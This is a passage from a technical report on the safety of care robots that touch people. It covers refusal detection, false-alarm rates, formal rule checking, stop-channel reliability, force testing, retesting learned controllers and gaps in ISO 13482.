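The researchers also asked 15 participants to compare three ways for the arm to move away when touched. Participants felt safest when the arm made the same movement wherever they touched it, but they thought moving directly away from the point of contact was the most appropriate reaction. A care robot could combine the two by backing straight off the skin and then moving to the same resting place every time.

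A person who pushes a robot may want to correct it rather than refuse it. *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) asked participants in a virtual living room how they would change the direction of a humanoid robot moving towards a puzzle on the floor. This scenario was designed to prompt touches on the arm or hand. The robot does not need to tell a correction from a refusal immediately, because it can yield to both and then ask whether the person wants it to continue.

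#### Faces and signs of stress

Recognising pain or distress from the face is much harder. Leven and colleagues recorded participants' expressions with two cameras along their ten-metre path, but discarded the results because several software packages frequently mislabelled the emotions. These errors occurred because the light was uneven, the cameras were too far away and participants often looked down. Conditions would be worse for a dressing robot, since a jumper can hide the whole face just when the person is most likely to panic.

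Physiological signals were not much clearer. Sweat-related changes in skin conductance were stronger when participants linked arms with the robot or rested a forearm on it than when they walked without contact. These were the worst-rated and best-rated forms of touch, so the signal did not distinguish unwelcome from welcome contact. Farajtabar and Charbonneau cite research that found physiological signals effective for measuring how safe people felt near a robot. Such signals may be useful additional evidence, but a rise could also come from the effort of standing up.

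The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist* describes a possible dressing robot with software that detects distress from speech and facial expressions, but does not report how accurate that software would be. For people who cannot describe their pain, nurses already use observation scales such as PAINAD, which combines breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be comforted. A robot could record some of these signs, but researchers would have to test it with people who have dementia, and Leven and colleagues excluded anyone with cognitive impairment.

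### When the controller treats a push as an error

Many controllers are designed to close any gap between the actual and intended positions of the robot's hand, including one that a person creates by pushing it away. Some also add a force that grows for as long as the gap remains:

F = Kx + K_i ∫x dt

Here x is the gap, K is the stiffness and K_i determines how quickly the extra force builds up. Suppose K is 200 N/m, K_i is 100 N/m per second, and someone holds the robot's hand 5 cm away from their chest. The robot pushes back with 10 N at first, and the force grows by 5 N for each second the person keeps refusing, reaching 30 N after four seconds.

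Learned policies can develop the same behaviour. In the GentleHumanoid experiments, a policy trained to withstand pushes gave way only at about 51 N, and a weak or bedridden person may be unable to push that hard. The simulated pushes in such training never represent a person who wants the robot to stop.

Training a policy to yield makes a robot arm easier to push away, but the arm can drift back as soon as the person relaxes. Sarathy and colleagues argue that robots need built-in mechanisms that can interrupt even automatic behaviour when consent changes. One way is to send the controller's measurement of the push to a separate refusal detector. If the push lasts more than a second, for example, the detector could cancel the task before the controller has built up much resistance.

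Written requirements, like controllers, can assume that a person who moves still wants the task to continue. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) translates 146 safety requirements for a dressing robot into formal logic. One requires the robot to pause its movement and remind the user to keep still if it detects a possible collision with them. This is sensible when someone has shifted by accident, but someone who moved because they wanted the robot to stop would hear an instruction to cooperate. The reminder should therefore include an offer to end the task.

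### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Suppose a detector checks for refusal once a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. A 30-minute session contains 1,800 checks, so the robot will stop without reason 1.8 times on average. The chance of completing a session without a false stop is 0.999^1800, or about 17%.

A stricter threshold reduces false stops but makes the detector miss more refusals. For example, suppose the detector scores each second of contact. During ordinary care, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During a refusal, the mean rises to 3.

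| False alarms per check | False stops in 30 minutes | Sessions without a false stop | Chance of catching a refusal in one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | Almost none | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 17% | 46% |
| 0.003% | 0.05 | 95% | 15% |

False stops can also make people ignore real refusals. If someone refuses in one session out of ten, the detector in the middle row produces 18 false stops for every refusal. A carer who has pressed "continue" after each false stop may well press it again when the person is really refusing.

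Requiring two alarms in a row before stopping works better than raising the threshold for a single alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, two consecutive false alarms occur about 0.18 times per session, and the detector catches about 90% of five-second refusals. A detector that stops at a single alarm would catch about 74% with the same number of false stops.

This calculation assumes that errors in successive seconds are independent, which is optimistic because an itch can last several seconds and produce a series of false alarms. Waiting for a second alarm also adds a one-second delay, during which the robot should already be reducing its force.

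The robot could make false alarms less disruptive by easing its pressure at the first sign of resistance, waiting five seconds and asking whether to continue. Eighteen such pauses would take only 90 seconds, or 5% of the session, although a massage client might still find them irritating. A clear "no" or a second push should end the task at once. If the person cannot answer the question, a carer needs to be close enough to look at them and decide whether to continue.

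Pausing is less suitable during a lift, so a lifting robot should rely more on signs of withdrawn consent that the person gives before their body leaves the bed, when stopping is still easy.

### Writing a refusal as a checkable rule

An instruction such as "respect the user's wishes" is too vague to test. Researchers have developed a language for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements into precise rules. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a firefighting drone and a dressing robot.

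The language uses *events*, which happen at a moment, and *measures*, which are values the robot can read at any time. A rule gives an event, the required response and, where needed, a deadline and exceptions. A rule for withdrawing consent from a dressing robot could look like this:

**when** RefusalDetected **then** GarmentReleased **within** 2 seconds **unless** personLeaning **then** GarmentReleased **within** 10 seconds

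The robot normally has two seconds to let go of the garment. If the person is leaning on its arm, it has ten, so that it can steady them first. Both times are illustrative.

The rule needs the second half of the exception because, if it ended after "unless personLeaning", it would not apply to someone leaning on the robot, and the robot would never have to let go. When several exceptions apply, the last one in the rule takes priority. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example in which a robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but must still open them if the user is also highly distressed.

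#### What a model checker can establish

A *model checker* is a program that explores every sequence of events that a model of the robot allows. It could prove that, in the model, GarmentReleased always follows RefusalDetected before the deadline. If the model can break this rule, the checker would produce a sequence that breaks it, which helps engineers find the mistake.

Checkers can also find rules that conflict. The home robot that Calinescu and colleagues describe must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds one minute after the robot finds someone on the floor who does not assent to a call. The robot must call by the third minute, but another rule forbids a call until the fourth. The researchers suggest removing the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute.

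A more serious conflict could go unnoticed. The cold-room rule requires the robot to finish dressing the person within a minute, while the new rule requires it to let go when they refuse. A person would see the contradiction at once. But the method that Getir Yaman and colleagues use compares two rules only if they have an event in common. DressingComplete and GarmentReleased are different events, so the method would not compare these rules. The designer would have to add the missing connection:

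**when** RefusalDetected **then not** DressingComplete **within** 5 minutes

If a person refuses 20 seconds after a robot starts dressing them in a cold room, one rule requires the robot to finish within the next 40 seconds and another forbids it to continue dressing them for five minutes. The checker can report this conflict, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. It would be reasonable to add an exception to the cold-room rule so that, if the person refuses, the robot offers a blanket and calls a carer.

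#### What it cannot establish

The proof covers only what happens after RefusalDetected occurs. If the detector misses the refusal, the robot can hold on to the garment indefinitely without breaking the rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a robot might infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, but their checker takes such measures as given.

Chakraborty and colleagues encountered a similar gap. Two of their original requirements were that the robot should listen for the user's speech while it was talking and that it should stop talking when the user spoke. Both became the same formal rule, which applies only after the robot has detected speech, so the requirement to listen was lost.

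A checker cannot determine the deadline either. Chakraborty and colleagues had to replace "in a timely manner" with a number, and for one corrective action they chose 30 seconds on the advice of an expert on dressing robots. That would be far too long to leave someone in a painful sleeve. For collision detection, they interpreted "a high level of accuracy" as a probability of at least 0.9. If the same threshold applied to detecting refusals, the robot could miss up to one in ten.

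In this kind of logic, "immediately" means only that the response occurs at the same step of the model as its trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the physical robot responds without delay. Engineers still have to measure how long the real gripper takes to open and whether the fabric comes free when it opens.

A learned policy makes verification harder, because a simple model of events cannot represent everything a large neural network might do. The rule is easier to verify if a small hand-written program receives the refusal signal, blocks the policy and releases the garment. Software can also enforce such rules while the robot is in use, and *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a proof of concept on a real robot. One of the experts who reviewed the paper's care-robot rules suggested replacing one rule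 with two complementary ones to better support the user's autonomy.

Writing the rule can show that a robot is unsuitable for a particular person. The Normative Requirements Repository's *CSI Cobot* lists HumanSaysStop among the events for a factory robot, but that does not help someone who cannot speak. Calinescu and colleagues argue that developers should halt a project if they cannot give the robot the capabilities its rules require. By that standard, a care home should not use a robot on a resident if the robot cannot detect the resident's only way of refusing.

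### Does consent to touch cover adaptation?

Someone who agrees to wear an exoskeleton has agreed to how it feels that day. If the controller adapts online, the device may behave quite differently a month later. For example, if the torque starts at 10 newton-metres and increases by 2% per session, it reaches about 18 newton-metres after 30 increases. The wearer might not notice any single change and so might never have a reason to object.

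Specific consent should therefore cover a range of behaviour, and the robot should ask again before going outside that range. If the wearer has agreed to increases of up to 20%, the controller in this example would have to ask before the tenth increase. It should compare the new torque with the last value the wearer accepted, because a comparison with the previous session would never show more than a 2% increase. The wearer should also be able to try the new setting before agreeing, since it is hard to tell from a percentage how a push will feel.

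Adaptation also uses information about the person's body, and that use requires separate consent. A person might welcome a better-timed push but not want the manufacturer to keep recordings of their gait, or might share the recordings but want the device to stay as it is. Consent to a personal adjustment does not cover helping to train a shared model for other customers, such as the one behind Aescape's massages.

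For a person to be able to withdraw consent to adaptation, the manufacturer has to store the last settings they accepted so that the robot can return to them. Restoring a torque or timing value is simple, but removing one person's influence from a shared neural network after training is much harder, so the manufacturer should ask before using that person's data.

Adaptation is riskiest when it changes the refusal detector itself. Suppose a resident with dementia pushes a washing robot away every morning, and a carer presses "continue" each time. If the software counts those pushes as false alarms, it will gradually raise its threshold for detecting that resident's refusals, and the people who refuse most often would become the least able to stop the robot.

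Checking safety limits during use would not prevent this. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vazquez Flores and Calinescu, 2025) describes software that updates its model of the dressing process from sensor data and combines this with formal verification. Such a system could keep every force within its limit while becoming less sensitive to refusal. The threshold for refusal should therefore stay fixed during use, or change only towards greater sensitivity. Before anyone raises the threshold, a person who knows the resident should watch the sessions and judge whether the pushes were false alarms.

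## How is a stop condition tested, and what happens when the controller changes?

A tester can calculate how reliably a stop signal reaches the motors and measure how much force remains on the body afterwards. Neither result shows how often a learned policy will make a stop necessary. Trials with people give only a rough estimate of this, because showing that a failure is very rare takes far more hours than a typical study provides. The most practical approach is to put the stop condition in a small, fixed part of the robot that engineers can test thoroughly, so that most of their test results remain valid when the policy changes.

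### How reliable is the stop channel?

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function partly by its average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when needed, for example because a relay's contacts have welded together and can no longer cut the power. IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the calculation in a handbook, *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019).

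Engineers start with each component's mean time to dangerous failure, preferably from the manufacturer's data sheet. A relay with a mean of 100 years, or 876,000 hours, fails dangerously about 1.1 times per million hours, which corresponds to performance level c. If an automatic self-test catches 90% of these faults in time, the rate falls to about 0.11 per million hours, which corresponds to level d. This calculation ignores failures of the self-test.

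In one of the standard's designs, the self-test must also run at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act, or else at the moment the function has to act. At 100 tests per stop, a feeding robot that someone stops 20 times during a 35-minute meal would need 2,000 self-tests, or about one a second. In designs with two channels, engineers must also guard against a single cause, such as overheating, disabling both. The standard awards points for eight kinds of precaution and requires at least 65 out of 100.

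The failure rate of the whole channel is then the sum of the rates for the sensor, the safety processor and the switch. If these are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3 per million hours, the channel's rate is 0.55, which is within level d.

IFA leaves the motors out of the calculation if a machine is harmless without power, because cutting their supply is enough. It makes an exception where outside forces act, as on a vertical axis, which may need an additional mechanical brake. By the same reasoning, the calculation for a robot that holds people up has to include its motors, brakes and lowering controller.

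IFA's main example, a paper-cutting guillotine, releases a trapped person more simply, using springs to move the knife and clamping bar back. A similar spring could open a dressing robot's gripper without power or software.

These calculations suit relays because relays fail at random. One may fail this year and another from the same batch in 30 years, so records from thousands of them give a useful average. A neural network does not wear out. If it outputs a harmful movement when a thick jumper hides the arm, every copy will do the same in the same situation, so a second copy offers no protection. The failure rate depends on how often people wear such jumpers, which no data sheet lists. IFA uses the term *systematic failures* for faults that only a design change or similar correction can remove, and warns that good failure probabilities do not protect against them.

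Random hardware faults can also corrupt a network's calculations. Deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to brief hardware errors, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and safety functions that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A network that passes a test for such errors may still fail on the thick jumper.

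### Measuring the force that remains

ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) describes how to measure contact between a robot and a person. The tester puts a measuring device where the body part would be and lets the robot pinch or hit it. For impacts, the measuring unit can move, as a free limb would, or stay fixed, in which case the tester converts the result.

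The specification covers robots used professionally in industry and services. It excludes consumer and medical robots, although testers may borrow its methods for them. It also excludes friction, shear and falls, so a tester could use it to measure how hard a robot arm clamps a thigh, but not how an exoskeleton cuff rubs.

A test of a stop condition has to keep recording force after the robot halts, because a motionless arm can keep pressing. Suppose an arm is pressing on the measuring device with 50 N when the tester triggers a stop. The useful results are the highest force after the trigger, the time until the force falls below a threshold such as 5 N, and any force that remains after ten seconds.

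The tester should also replace the policy with a program that commands the hardest push the software allows. A learned policy might press gently in every trial, so the force limit would never have to act. With the substitute program, the limit has to act every time, and the result remains valid after the policy is retrained.

ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020), a collection of tests for personal care robots, includes a test of stopping distance and another of force control during intended and unintended contact. According to their headings, both apply only to mobile robots, and the stopping-distance test concerns obstacles on the ground. Distance alone is a poor measure for an arm that is already touching someone, because the same extra travel adds far more force with a stiff arm than with a compliant one.

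Other tests in the collection, including those for command devices, apply to all personal care robots. The command device tests check what happens when someone disconnects a device, when several devices send commands, and when a wireless device loses contact. They are useful for testing a wireless stop button.

The collection also has a clause on the "reliability of autonomous decisions and actions", but the clause's only procedure is object identification. A dressing robot could identify the sleeve and the arm correctly and still keep pulling after a snag. The tests had hardly been tried when ISO published them, so even a pass in object identification would be weak evidence.

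One of ISO's electrical tests would be a good model for stop tests because it uses both a new robot and one that has completed a normal lifetime's worth of cycles. Worn brakes may hold less firmly, and a worn pad may concentrate the force on a smaller area, so a stop that works on a new robot may not work five years later.

ISO recommends using dummies and remote operation where possible, which is sensible when a test is meant to provoke a failure. But a dummy does not tense up or try to pull its arm free, so cautious trials with people are still necessary afterward.

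### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. To find an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For large N, the solution is close to

p = 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate is therefore probably below 1%. If one of the trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/N.

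The same rule works for hours of use. The table applies it to the performance levels, using the limits IFA lists. The last column is for 100 robots that each work eight hours a day.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 weeks |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
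| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.4 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 10 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 103 years |

Studies of robots that touch people are far smaller. Mulkana and colleagues' handover robot stayed below its force limit in all 360 trials with people. If each trial took ten seconds, the robot worked for one hour, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about three per hour. Level d is three million times stricter, so showing it this way would take three million hours without a failure. Even the Aescape massage tables, with roughly 12,000 sessions a month, would need about 42 years to collect that many hours if each session lasted half an hour.

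A policy does not have to reach level d by itself if an independent safety function catches its errors. But the comparison shows that failure-free trials cannot replace that safety function.

The number of participants can matter more than the number of trials. The 360 handovers involved only 12 people. If the robot failed only with people who had a certain hand tremor, 30 trials with one person would reveal little more than the first few trials did. For a failure that depends entirely on the person, N is 12, and the problem could still affect about one person in five. Most of the dressing and feeding studies described earlier had 15 participants or fewer, and many participants were healthy adults.

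Testers can collect evidence about the stop channel much faster. Suppose someone uses the stop button once every eight hours. To keep failed stops below one per million hours, fewer than one press in 125,000 may fail, and showing this takes 375,000 presses without a failure. A rig that pressed the button every ten seconds would finish in 43 days. Such a rig tests the button, the wiring and the switches, but because it repeats one situation, it would not show whether the robot can release a person who has twisted round inside a sleeve.

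Staging rare events also saves time. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in tests more often than they occur in real use. If a sleeve snags in one dressing out of 100, 300 ordinary dressings would include about three snags. A tester who stages 300 snags and sees a safe release each time can estimate that the release fails in less than 1% of snags, or less than about one in 10,000 dressings. This works only if the staged snags resemble real ones. TR 5469 cautions that statistical results depend on test conditions being similar enough to real use.

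### What does a proof about a safety filter establish?

A safety filter can be small enough for engineers to prove that it works for every possible command. The barrier-function filter described earlier lets an arm advance at no more than

v = α(L − F)/k

where L is the force limit, F is the current force, k is the assumed stiffness of the flesh and α sets how quickly the arm may approach the limit. Suppose the filter updates its command every Δt seconds, and the flesh really has a stiffness of k_true. By the next update, the force can have risen to

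F_next = F + (k_true/k) × αΔt × (L − F)

If the force starts below the limit, it cannot pass the limit as long as

(k_true/k) × αΔt ≤ 1

The policy does not appear in this condition, so the proof holds for any policy, including one that engineers retrain next year.

Whether the proof holds does depend on the body. With the values from the earlier example (k = 10 N/mm, α = 5 per second and Δt = 0.1 seconds), it covers flesh with a stiffness of up to 20 N/mm. The ISO body model uses 35 N/mm for the back and 75 N/mm for the hand, so neither is covered. If the filter updates every 0.01 seconds instead, the limit rises to 200 N/mm. A faster filter can therefore work with a less accurate model of the body.

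The proof also assumes that the person does not move towards the robot. If someone whose flesh has a stiffness of 10 N/mm leans into a stiff arm at 100 mm/s, they add 100 N in a tenth of a second. With the faster filter, they add 10 N before the robot can respond. The force sensor must also be accurate, the motors must follow the filter's commands, and the contact must be somewhere the sensor can detect it. Testers can measure all of these much more easily than they can predict every output of a neural network.

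Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof covers only the size of the force, not how long it lasts or when it acts. A proof of the whole controller would be more useful, but according to TR 5469, formal proof is hardly possible for a complete AI application because there is too much code, and would probably work only for parts of the application.

TR 5469 also points out that a monitor has to intervene while the machine can still reach a safe state. For a lifting robot, this is harder to prove than compliance with a force limit. If the monitor waits until the person's hips have swung past the edge of the bed, lowering the person straight down is no longer safe, even if every force has stayed within its limit. Engineers would have to prove that a safe way down exists from every position the filter allows, which requires a model of how the person's weight might shift.

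### Simulation and the search for failures

Testers can use simulation to run tests that would be dangerous or too slow with people, and to combine faults that would be difficult to produce together on a real robot. In *fault injection*, the tester deliberately makes one part fail and observes how the rest responds. The table gives examples for robots that touch people.

| Fault | Desired response | What to measure |
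|---|---|---|
| The camera image freezes while a sleeve is moving | The robot stops pulling and slackens the fabric | Highest pull and time to release |
| The force sensor keeps sending its last reading | The robot detects the fault and backs away | Remaining force, with a separate instrument |
| The policy commands its hardest push | The filter caps the force, or a monitor stops the robot | Highest force and its duration |
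| The power fails during a lift | The robot lowers the person slowly | Speed of descent and landing position |
| The cable of the stop button comes loose | The robot starts its release procedure | Delay after disconnection |

Testers should repeat these faults on the real robot with a dummy. As TR 5469 notes, physical tests can reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

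The report also recommends starting from a list of hazards and checking that the tests cover reasonable variations of each. For a caught sleeve, a tester might vary the garment, arm position, speed, body size and side of the body. Five garments, four arm positions, three speeds, three body sizes and two sides make 360 combinations. Covering every pair of values, such as each garment with each arm position, takes at least 20 tests. Twenty tests are quick enough to run on a real robot, but they could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

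Testers can also change something that should not affect the robot's behavior. If a robot releases a caught blue sleeve but keeps pulling when the same sleeve is red, the tester has found a fault without needing to know the ideal movement. A search program can also repeatedly adjust the arm position, fabric friction and movement timing to find the combination that produces the most force.

Such a search is good at finding failures but does not show how common they are. If it finds 40 dangerous snags, they could all involve positions people rarely adopt. The 3/N rule does not apply to a search that finds none, because the program selected the trials instead of drawing them at random from ordinary use.

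The simulator can also be wrong about the body, especially where cloth or soft tissue is involved. TR 5469 therefore calls for developers to validate the simulator before relying on it. One way is to run the same 50 snags in simulation and on an instrumented arm, then compare the forces. If the simulator predicts a peak of 12 N and the arm measures 18 N, running thousands more simulated trials will not correct the error.

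### What must engineers test again after a change?

Retraining can alter behaviour that engineers did not mean to change. In conventional software, they can often test each safety measure separately. In a neural network, according to TR 5469, data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. So if engineers add recordings of people scratching an itch to reduce a dressing robot's needless stops, they have to retest its response to refusal as well as to scratching.

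The SCSC (2022), a network of safety engineers, describes using a separate data set for assurance, independent of the development team. For a care robot, this set could include recordings of refusals, snags and stumbles. If developers trained the controller on these recordings, a good test result might show only that it had memorised them.

Engineers also need to know what changed. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, recommends version control for hardware, software, data and external software libraries. A new library version could change a controller's timing even if the policy stays the same.

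The next table suggests which evidence can survive common changes. It assumes that the stop channel and the filter are separate from the policy.

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Reliability of the stop channel; proof of the filter | All tests of the policy's behaviour; how often the filter and monitor intervene |
| Smaller or compressed network | The same | The same, plus response time |
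| New force limit | Reliability of the stop channel | Proof with the new value; force measurements; task trials |
| New gripper or cuff | Reliability of the stop electronics | Force, pressure and release tests; the filter's assumptions; task trials |
| New force sensor | Tests of parts that do not use it | Reliability calculation; accuracy and delay; fault injection; any policy that uses its readings |
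| New group of users | Reliability of the electronics | Choice of safe state; force limits; access to the stop device; trials with that group |

TR 5469 likewise recommends analysing the effect of each change, retesting the changed and affected parts, and revalidating the whole system if the effect is large enough. It suggests planning during development for foreseeable changes, with a protocol that specifies how to handle each one.

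A fixed filter reduces retesting, but it doesn't make every new policy equally safe. Suppose a force monitor stopped one dressing in 200 before an update and stops one in 20 afterwards. The monitor has not changed, but people now experience ten times as many stops, and each stop is another chance for the release to fail. Manufacturers should therefore set a maximum intervention rate for each update and withdraw any version that exceeds it.

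Frequent updates also limit what a manufacturer can learn from experience. A hundred robots that work eight hours a day collect about 24,000 hours a month. If the manufacturer retrains the policy every month and treats each version as new, even a month without failures can only show that the failure rate is below about one in 8,000 hours. That bound is too high for even level a, the weakest performance level. Evidence from an earlier version still has some value if the new one behaves similarly, but the 3/N rule gives no way to calculate how much.

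#### Testing a controller that adapts during use

A controller that adapts online can change thousands of times between an engineer's visits. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier tests, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

Testers can cover the whole permitted range before anyone uses the robot if the controller adapts only a few settings. Suppose an exoskeleton adapts only its peak torque, the timing of the peak and how fast the torque rises. If each setting has a minimum and a maximum, testers can try all eight combinations of extremes, along with some intermediate values in case the worst combination lies between them. With ten settings, there are 1,024 combinations. If the software can change a million weights in a neural network, nobody can test every combination of extremes. Adaptation should therefore use a few settings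 with a clear physical meaning, and fixed code outside the adapting software should enforce their limits.

The example classification in TR 5469 is stricter and allows learning during use only at level D, where the AI's behaviour is separated and controlled well enough to keep it from affecting the safety function. At levels A to C, AI forms part of a safety function, helps engineers develop one, or affects one indirectly, and it may learn only during development.

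A learned exoskeleton controller could belong to level C rather than level D, even with a separate torque limiter. The report's example of an indirect effect, which would put the AI at level C, is a change in how often a safety system has to act. A controller that gradually learns to push harder could have this effect on the limiter. To justify level D, the manufacturer would probably have to show that the permitted adaptation cannot make the limiter act much more often. A refusal detector that triggers the stop would be part of the safety function itself, so under this scheme it should not learn during use.

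TR 5469 describes methods but does not set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, engineers should use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as unchanged, with specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

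Installing an update can create a hazard too. TR 5469 lists two questions for designers of systems that update their models: when it is safe to install an update, and how to detect a failed one. A robot that touches people should install updates only when nobody is in contact with it. It should then test its stop channel before the next session and return to the previous version if the test fails. An exoskeleton should also notify the wearer of the change and begin with low assistance, because a controller that has passed every laboratory test may still feel unfamiliar on the first step.

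## Where does ISO 13482 fail to cover adaptive behaviour?

ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of everything a personal care robot does, so in principle it covers learned behaviour. It is weak on controllers that keep changing after the assessment and on people who refuse to be touched. Neither the 2014 edition nor the 2024 draft of its successor has a separate clause for either case.

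ISO sells the standard for 204 Swiss francs, but the contents list, the introduction and part of the official guidance are free. These show which hazards the standard lists and how ISO expects designers to deal with them. The wording of most requirements is not public, so a gap that appears clear from the clause titles may be narrower in the full text.

### How the 2014 edition works

Before ISO 13482, the only international safety standard for robots was the one for industrial robots, as ISO (2019) explains in its guidance. The new standard has specific requirements for the three types of personal care robot that were closest to the market:

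- *Mobile servant robots* fetch objects or bring information.
- *Physical assistant robots* support a person's movements or add to their strength.
- *Person carrier robots* transport people.

Manufacturers may apply the standard to other personal care robots. Accenture, a consultancy, lists getting out of bed, bathing, dressing and combing hair as tasks for physical assistant robots.

A manufacturer starts by defining the robot's limits, meaning what it is for, who will use it and where. The manufacturer then looks for hazards, using a checklist that ISO describes as incomplete. For each unacceptable risk, it first tries to change the design, then adds safeguards, and relies on warnings only for the risk that remains. A dressing robot might have motors too weak to injure a shoulder, a force monitor, and an instruction not to use it after shoulder surgery. Clause 5 of the standard follows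 this order hazard by hazard.

The guidance includes a chart for scoring a risk from 1 to 6, based on how serious the injury could be, how often the person is exposed to the hazard, how likely the harmful event is, and whether the person could notice it and get away. The manufacturer decides which scores are acceptable, normally with a written justification.

A safeguard that depends on the control system needs a performance level. In the usual chart from ISO 13849-1, the required level depends on the severity of harm, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. For a robot that dresses someone every day, the force monitor needs level b if the worst likely injury is a bruise and the person can pull away, but level e if the person has fragile bones and cannot pull away. Manufacturers can therefore account for frailty with this method if they know who will use the robot.

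Clause 6 recommends performance levels for typical robots, separately for high-risk and low-risk versions of each type. ISO treats these levels as a starting point. A manufacturer may use a lower level if its own assessment gives one, but should document substantial reasons for doing so.

One worked example in the guidance is a 150 kg robot that fetches and carries things for older people at home. During the assessment, its designers restrict it to homes with no steps and no slope of 5 degrees or more, and rule out handling knives or very hot objects. Each restriction removes some hazards from the analysis. This method is sensible for floors and knives, which people can check, but it is much harder to apply to a learned policy, because nobody can list in advance the arm positions in which the robot will pull a sleeve in the wrong direction.

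### What the guidance asks of a stop

ISO's alternatives to a protective stop are adjusting the robot's speed to the distance and speed of obstacles, and steering around them. Both are useful before contact, but a robot already holding someone's forearm has no distance left to manage, so neither specifies what it should do after a stop command.

The guidance mentions a strategy for controlled disengagement but does not specify how quickly the robot must let go or how much force may remain. A manufacturer could therefore write a careful release procedure for each task or a single sentence about opening the gripper, and either would count as a strategy.

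The guidance is stricter about force. It recommends keeping intended contact free of "pain or discomfort", and discomfort normally starts before pain. A massage robot that used the industrial pressure limits would not meet this recommendation, because most volunteers felt some pain at those pressures.

ISO 13482 also distinguishes modes of operation by how often the person and the robot interact. In autonomous mode they rarely interact, as when a robot tidies a room alone. In semi-autonomous mode they interact often, and the person controls the robot only indirectly. The distinction does not depend on whether the controller is learned or hand-written, or whether it changes in use.

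When ISO wrote the guidance, it considered the autonomy of personal care robots low and often limited to simple decisions. It therefore assumed that the manufacturer "still carries the full responsibility" for what the robot does autonomously. Users are not responsible for harm from the robot's decisions as long as they use it as intended. ISO expected robots to become more autonomous and clause 5.12, on autonomous decisions, to grow in later editions.

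### What the second edition would change

The clause takes up about one page in both the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft, judging by the page numbers in their contents lists. Length is a crude measure, since a single sentence could specify who must reassess a robot that has retrained itself, but other parts of the standard did expand.

| Subject | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous decisions and actions | Clause 5.12, about one page | Clause 4.12, about one page |
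| Robot stopping | Clause 6.2, about three pages | Clause 6.2, about three pages, including a part on braking |
| Force control | Clause 6.7, less than a page | Clause 6.8, less than a page |
| General verification and validation | Clause 7, less than a page | Clause 7, about a page at most |
| Reliability of safety functions | Clause 6.1, about two pages | Clause 6.1, about a page, plus Annex C, about 17 pages |

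Annex C probably makes the biggest difference to stopping. It sets performance requirements for safety functions, and ISO labels it normative, so a manufacturer has to follow it to comply. This should make it harder to justify a cheap, unreliable stop circuit, but it would not make a learned policy any less likely to need stopping.

The draft also has separate headings for preventing an unintended start or restart and for moving a robot in an emergency. Neither heading appears in the contents list for the 2014 safety functions. Both matter when someone is trapped under a robot's arm, because a helper must be able to move the arm and the robot must not then resume its task.

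The revised standard has a separate chapter on wearable robots, which covers loss of power, putting the device on and taking it off, excessive assistive force, movement beyond a joint's range, and badly coordinated motion. ISO's list of main changes also includes new clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, but nothing on machine learning.

Learning was not a reason for the revision either. ISO explained in its proposal that the market had been at an early stage in 2014, so the first edition had not sufficiently covered the hazards specific to each robot type. Some requirements had also not reflected which parts robot makers could get. The committee planned to draw on manufacturers' experience of certification, which would mostly have come from robots with simpler controllers than those researchers train today.

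The revision of ISO 13482 has been slow. ISO confirmed the 2014 text in 2020, started revising it in November 2021 and put a draft to a vote between August and November 2024. It registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed that draft as in the approval phase, and there is no sign that it has been published since. The final text may differ from the 2024 draft.

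### Behaviour that changes after certification

The closest thing to a rule on adaptation is a note in the 2019 guidance that whoever is responsible for altering the software beyond the manufacturer's limits must reassess the risks. Its strength depends on what those limits describe.

ISO's example is a non-medical robot that someone uses for a medical task. Such limits concern the robot's purpose, and a controller can change a great deal without changing that purpose. A robot "for dressing adults at home" is still within its limit if it learns to pull twice as hard.

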